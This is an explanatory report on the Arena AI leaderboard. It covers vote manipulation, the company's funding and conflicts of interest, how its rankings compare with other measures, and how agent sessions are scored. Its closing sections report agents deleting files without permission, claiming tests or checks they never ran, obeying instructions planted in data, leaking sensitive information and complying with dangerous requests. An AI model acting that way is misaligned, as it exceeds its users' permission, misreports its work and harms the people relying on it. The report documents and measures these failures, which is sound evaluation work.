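People outside the platform could also try to change a ranking by voting dishonestly. In 2025, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues studied this risk with a simulated copy of the leaderboard and found that roughly a thousand votes could shift models' ranks if the platform had no defences. They then worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on measures to prevent this kind of manipulation.

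A thousand votes is far more than the two whose removal changed the leader in the dropped-votes study, but that study could pick out the most influential votes after the fact, which no voter can do. The simulation is therefore a more realistic measure of risk, though it shows what was possible without defences, not that anyone did it. Singh and colleagues did not look for real cases, which they said would be hard to find without Arena's complete raw data.

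The platform filters votes for anomalous voters and revealed model identities. It also tests visitors to block bots, limits votes from one network address, and uses software to look for malicious users. The identity filter flagged less than 4% of votes in July 2025. These measures make cheating harder, but outsiders cannot measure how much cheating goes undetected. Leaderboards with few votes are the most vulnerable, since the same number of false votes makes up a larger share of the total.

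Singh and colleagues point out that Arena tells developers, unlike ordinary visitors, when testing begins and which codename their model has, so a dishonest employee would know what to vote for. They did not investigate whether any employees had voted this way.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena began as a university project and is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, the company's paid service started in September 2025 and gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users.

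| Date | Funding | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million raised | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million raised at a valuation of $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | No new round | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million raised at a valuation of $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

The May figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Reuters reported in January that the company's valuation had tripled in about eight months. The investment news site HedgeCo.Net reported the October figures in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) and named Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors.

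Annualised revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Arena's customers pay for what they use instead of a fixed subscription, so the company could earn much less than the annualised figure if they ran fewer evaluations. The analyst firm Sacra infers from the rapid growth that early sales came mainly from a few large customers, such as leading AI labs. If so, losing one of them would reduce Arena's revenue substantially.

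This is a conflict of interest, because Arena has reasons to keep the largest developers satisfied and those developers care about their ranks. Sacra adds that revenue rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer runs. If companies pay for private tests on those terms, a limit of three variants would cost Arena money. Even if Arena alters no votes, the conflict could influence smaller decisions, such as how many variants to allow, when to stop showing an old model, or how much data to share.

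Arena argued in January 2026 that the same demand serves the public. Explaining why it raised money, Arena said labs need feedback they can act on to improve their models, and businesses need to know which model suits them. In mid-2026, Angelopoulos described the platform as "free and independent" and said Arena evaluates the labs' models openly. Arena's main safeguards are its public ranking code, the portion of votes it releases, its log of changes to the method, and its rule that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation, but can learn little from them about private tests or the adjustments to how often models appear.

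The company also has a commercial incentive to be fair, since labs would have little use for a ranking that nobody trusted. That incentive works only if outsiders can detect unfairness. The unequal sampling and unannounced removals were discovered only because a competitor had the data and a motive to look.

No audit so far can show whether payment affects the rankings. Singh and colleagues' data ended in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling evaluations, so those sales can't have caused the practices they found. A new audit would need to compare paying and non-paying developers on how many variants they test, how often their models appear and how soon Arena retires them. Arena has those records and could publish them without revealing any conversations.

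## Do arena rankings agree with other measures?

A leaderboard can rank models by the wrong qualities even if nobody games it. One way to check is to compare its ranking with one from another source, such as a test with an answer key, a panel of experts or a record of finished tasks.

### What a correlation between two leaderboards shows

Researchers often summarise such a comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on how many places each model moves between the two lists:

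rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of the squared moves) / (n × (n² - 1))

Here n is the number of models. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Suppose two leaderboards rank 20 models and agree on sixth to twentieth place but list the top five in opposite orders. Those five models differ by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 places. The squares of these differences add up to 40, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.97. If the leaderboards ranked 100 models and differed only in this way, the correlation would be above 0.999. Two lists can therefore look nearly identical by this measure and still lead someone choosing among the top models to opposite choices.

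The correlation between two leaderboards' scores is also higher when the models vary widely in quality. If the models' general quality has a standard deviation of s points, and each leaderboard adds independent variation with a standard deviation of e points, the expected correlation is s² / (s² + e²). With s at 100 and e at 20, that is 0.96. Among leading models, if s is only 10, it falls to 0.2, although both leaderboards are just as accurate.

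A high correlation also doesn't prove that two leaderboards measure the same quality. Newer models tend to be better at mathematics, prose and code, so almost any two tests will rank a 2026 model above one from 2023. The agreement can weaken when developers train for one of the tests. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, its ArenaHard results improved but its exam score didn't.

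### Benchmarks turned into contests

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether pairwise comparisons can recover a known ranking of models. They took five benchmarks with answer keys and removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers. A small language model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared two answers at a time without seeing the key and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

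| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 12 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 13 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

The paper's abstract reports a Spearman correlation above 0.9 for all five benchmarks. This is correct for four of them, but the other has 11 misplaced pairs among 11 models, which is too many for a correlation that high.

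The most surprising result was on SimpleQA, where the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly but put 80% of the pairs in the right order. When Remeli and Hardt had it mark each answer right or wrong instead, the resulting ranking put 38% of the pairs in the wrong order.

A judge can do this partly because weaker models show other signs of weakness. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet these comparisons alone put 84% of pairs in the right order. One sign was "echo", where a model keeps repeating itself after its final answer. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to answers in 500 pairs and had a stronger model, o3, judge them. When the two answers were equally right or wrong, repetition in the first one cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

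Echo was a useful clue to accuracy because the less accurate models did it more. Removing the repetition would have raised a model's rank even if none of its answers were corrected. Remeli and Hardt did not test models tuned to win comparisons.

The study also doesn't show how well human votes track accuracy, because the judge had to pick the answer more likely to be correct, while Arena's visitors pick whichever they prefer. People and language models also have different biases. Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Correcting for style and self-preference hardly changed Remeli and Hardt's rankings, but the human crowd in Wu and Aji's study gave length more weight than major errors.

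The study also doesn't settle the order of models with similar accuracy. Remeli and Hardt dropped models until no two were within one percentage point in accuracy, which removed 22% of them on average. On GSM8K, putting these models back had little effect on the correlation, but near-ties at the top would barely affect it anyway.

### Preference and factual accuracy on Arena

In July 2026 Arena compared its human votes with the accuracy of the same answers. It sampled about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles and extracted more than 2 million claims that could be checked on the web. AI search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated these estimates against verified claims. The answer with the higher average probability won the "factuality battle", and a larger gap counted as a stronger win.

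Arena then fitted one set of scores to both kinds of result by minimising

(1 - w) × misfit to the human votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

An optional view of the leaderboard gives factuality a weight w, which is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking uses only the votes, and at 100% it uses only factuality.

The two kinds of score had only a weak positive correlation. As the weight on factuality rose, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 dropped sharply. Among the large developers, only OpenAI had steadily improved on both measures.

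Voters would struggle to spot most of the errors. In text battles, 87% of the claims were true, and the average answer made five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim, and a voter would have to check every claim to find it.

The weak correlation may also have causes other than missed errors. Arena averages over claims, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than an answer with a single true claim, even though a reader might learn more from the first. Voters who value detail would prefer the first answer even if they noticed its error. The search agents can also be wrong, and Arena's post gives no error rate for them.

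Remeli and Hardt found much closer agreement, but they used questions where only correctness mattered. People on Arena also ask for poems, plans and explanations, and in about a quarter of text battles neither answer contained a claim that Arena could check.

### Raters who know the subject

SciArena's experts mostly agreed with one another, but that doesn't show that experts rank models differently from other people. When graduate students re-judged Chatbot Arena's battles, for example, they put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of Llama 2, as the site's visitors had.

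*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The participants compared pairs of unlabelled literature reviews, some by AI systems and some by people, and gave five separate verdicts on each pair. The roughly 3,000 judgements produced a different ranking for each criterion.

| Author of the review | Literature coverage | Research suggestions | Overall usefulness |
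|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,787 | 1,522 | 1,669 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,633 | 1,273 | 1,449 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,176 | 1,323 | 1,286 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,129 | 1,100 | 1,136 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 863 | 1,178 | 1,117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 446 | 470 | 400 |

GPT-5.2 was the best AI system overall, but Sonar Deep Research made better suggestions for future work. Claude Opus 4.5 led Qwen Deep Research by 266 points on coverage but trailed it by 78 on suggestions. AI systems won 208 (23%) of the 904 decisive comparisons with human work.

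Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of the nine AI systems, although it had ranked first with the general public in HUMAINE. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the two rankings compared it with different systems, and a literature review is a very different task from a chat about health. To isolate the effect of expertise, an organiser would have to show the same reviews to experts and ordinary visitors.

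*LitReview Arena* also suggests that Remeli and Hardt's success with an AI judge may not generalise. Rankings by existing AI judges had a correlation of only 0.47 with the experts' ranking, and the judges did worst on structure and research suggestions. The 0.47 figure is imprecise because there were only about ten entries to rank. After Zhao and colleagues calibrated a judge on the experts' choices, the correlation rose to almost 0.8, about the same as the correlation between experts.

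### Voters who can use the result

Code may look sound and still fail when someone runs it. BigCodeArena therefore runs the models' code before people vote, and Arena's web development leaderboard lets visitors try the two websites the models built.

Chi, Hsu and colleagues released much of the data from such votes in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026). Seven of the nine researchers list Arena as an affiliation. The team analysed 6,858 decisive votes by users who had spent one to ten minutes with the two sites, and tested how well AI judges could predict the users' choices.

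| What the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received | Agreement with the user's vote |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code and a record of an AI agent using the site | 69.1% |

The gains suggest that people's votes partly reflect how a site behaves, which isn't obvious from the code alone. But the gains are small, and a second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not clearly improve. The study tests judges and does not rank the models that built the sites, so it does not show whether trying the sites changed the models' order. An organiser could test this by letting a random half of voters use the sites and showing the rest only screenshots.

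Chi and colleagues built a separate set of correctness tests from 67 sessions in which people had agents make games. They turned users' complaints, such as a character falling through a platform, into 412 requirements and checked by hand whether each was met. Because every requirement began as a complaint, the set contains only faults that users noticed, and it could easily lack security holes and errors in rarely used parts of a program.

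In *Computer Agent Arena*, visitors watch two unnamed agents operate computers and say which did better. They also report whether each agent completed the task correctly, so the organisers can find cases where people preferred the agent that failed. *Computer Agent Arena* reports that results on fixed benchmarks differ substantially from these user-led evaluations, which could mean that the benchmarks are too narrow, that users overlook failures, or both.

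### From votes to behaviour in agent sessions

Comparing two agents side by side is impractical when a task takes an hour and hundreds of steps. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, gives each user a single agent instead. Arena randomly picks the main model for the session, does not name it, and records what happens. In one week, Arena (2026) logged 160,480 tasks, and the most common type was writing code.

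Arena announced in its changelog that the ranking would use signals such as file downloads, disapproval, retries and steerability. Arena recorded more than 50,000 downloads that week, but downloads were not among the five signals in the first score.

| Signal at launch | What Arena measured | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | User |
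| Praise vs complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after a correction | User |
| Bash recovery | Turns needed to recover from a failed command | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

For each signal, a model's "net improvement" is its average result minus the average across all models. Because Arena assigns models at random, differences cannot arise from different kinds of users choosing different models. By 13 August, Arena had ranked 49 models and recorded 1,793,983 sessions (Arena, 2026). Claude Opus 5, at its "High" setting, scored 12.19% above the average model.

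Three of the five signals still depend on the user's opinion. A user who believes a false statement may click "approve", just as a voter would choose the answer containing it. The two technical signals don't, but an agent can run every command smoothly and still build the wrong thing.

Random assignment also does not guarantee a fair comparison when only some sessions count. People who give up without clicking or complaining are left out. If some models cause more people to do this, those models' scores on confirmed success and praise will be too high.

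### How new definitions changed the scores

Arena corrected a similar flaw in two of its signals. Until 30 September, its steerability signal measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, which was misleading.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that users corrected, out of 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Corrections the model then handled well | 18 | 3 |
| Score under the old rule | 90% | 75% |
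| Turns that needed no correction | 80% | 96% |

Model A makes five times as many mistakes as Model B but scores higher under the old rule. The new rule covers every turn that Arena can judge and gives repeated corrections more weight, so Model B would probably lead.

On 12 October, Arena replaced its "bash recovery" score with "bash reliability". The old score counted the turns a model took to recover from a failed command, so it ignored sessions without failures. A model that failed only on very hard tasks and recovered slowly could rank below one that constantly made typing errors and fixed them immediately. The new score counts failures per command. Arena also replaced the simple rules for detecting failures with an AI judge, because the rules had counted some empty searches as failures and missed errors inside longer commands.

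Arena said that many models shifted after the bash change, but its changelog gives no amounts. The models had not changed, so the new definition caused all of the movement. Both new definitions are more sensible than the old ones, since a model no longer has to make mistakes to earn credit. But Arena changed steerability partly because the old score did not reward the newest leading models. If an organiser revises a measure until the expected models do well, the measure is no longer an independent check on those expectations.

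By 18 November, the overall index gave equal weight to task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise, steerability and bash reliability, and no longer included tool hallucination. The help page *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* (2026) still gave the old rule for bash reliability in one place, so readers could not easily tell what the score meant.

The choice of signals affects even the top places. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and 158 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion alone, Sonnet led with 1,346, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. Fable's large overall lead therefore came from the other three signals, so someone who cares only about task completion has little reason to prefer Fable.

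### Conduct that the answer doesn't reveal

An agent can claim that it ran every test when it ran none. A voter who reads only the final message may prefer that claim to an admission that the work is unfinished.

Arena introduced its Alignment Index in October 2026 to track three such failures. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted. False attribution credits the user with something the evidence contradicts, and deceptive completion presents unfinished work as finished. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best and found that newer generations did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not. The index counts only failures that Arena detects, so it could overrate the safety of an agent that hides its failures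 well.

A controlled test makes violations easier to detect. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) placed 19 models in simulated business software that blocked and recorded every change they tried to make. Of the 2,304 runs in which an agent gave an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation. The most common violations were making false claims about actions or records, obeying instructions planted in the data, and sending sensitive information to the wrong people. Many of the violations did not show in the agents' answers.

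A model could also commit few violations in that test without doing the task well, since a model that attempts little has few chances to do harm. Amazon's Nova Pro was in the group with the fewest violations, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of 122 runs.

Arena also left votes out of its first agent safety ranking, released on 3 December. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Arena ran 735 dangerous requests from real conversations five times each on 15 open-weight models, without internet access, and another AI system graded the results. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The average model complied at least once in five attempts for 28.8% of the requests. A single battle would often miss this occasional compliance, and a voter who made the request might prefer the model that complied.

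### What a quick vote can judge

The evidence supports trusting votes most for qualities that a person experiences directly.

| Quality | What a voter can judge in a few minutes | What a fuller check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and clarity | Most of it, for that reader | Other readers |
| Visible function | Much of it, if the voter can use the result | Longer use, including rare cases |
| Factual accuracy | Obvious errors, or errors in a familiar subject | Looking up the claims |
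| Safety and honesty about work done | Very little | A record of the agent's actions and repeated tests |
| Long-run usefulness | Almost nothing | Following up after the person has used the result |

None of the studies described here links votes to later outcomes, such as whether people who preferred a piece of advice were still glad of it a month later, or whether the winning program kept working. Agent Arena comes closest, but it collects no signals after the session ends.

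Arena users can connect an agent to their code on GitHub, where the agent submits its changes as a "pull request" for the user to accept or reject. With users' permission, Arena could check whether they accepted the changes and whether the code was still in use three months later. Since Arena already assigns the models at random, if one model's code clearly survived more often than another's, that would be good evidence that it had done more lasting work.
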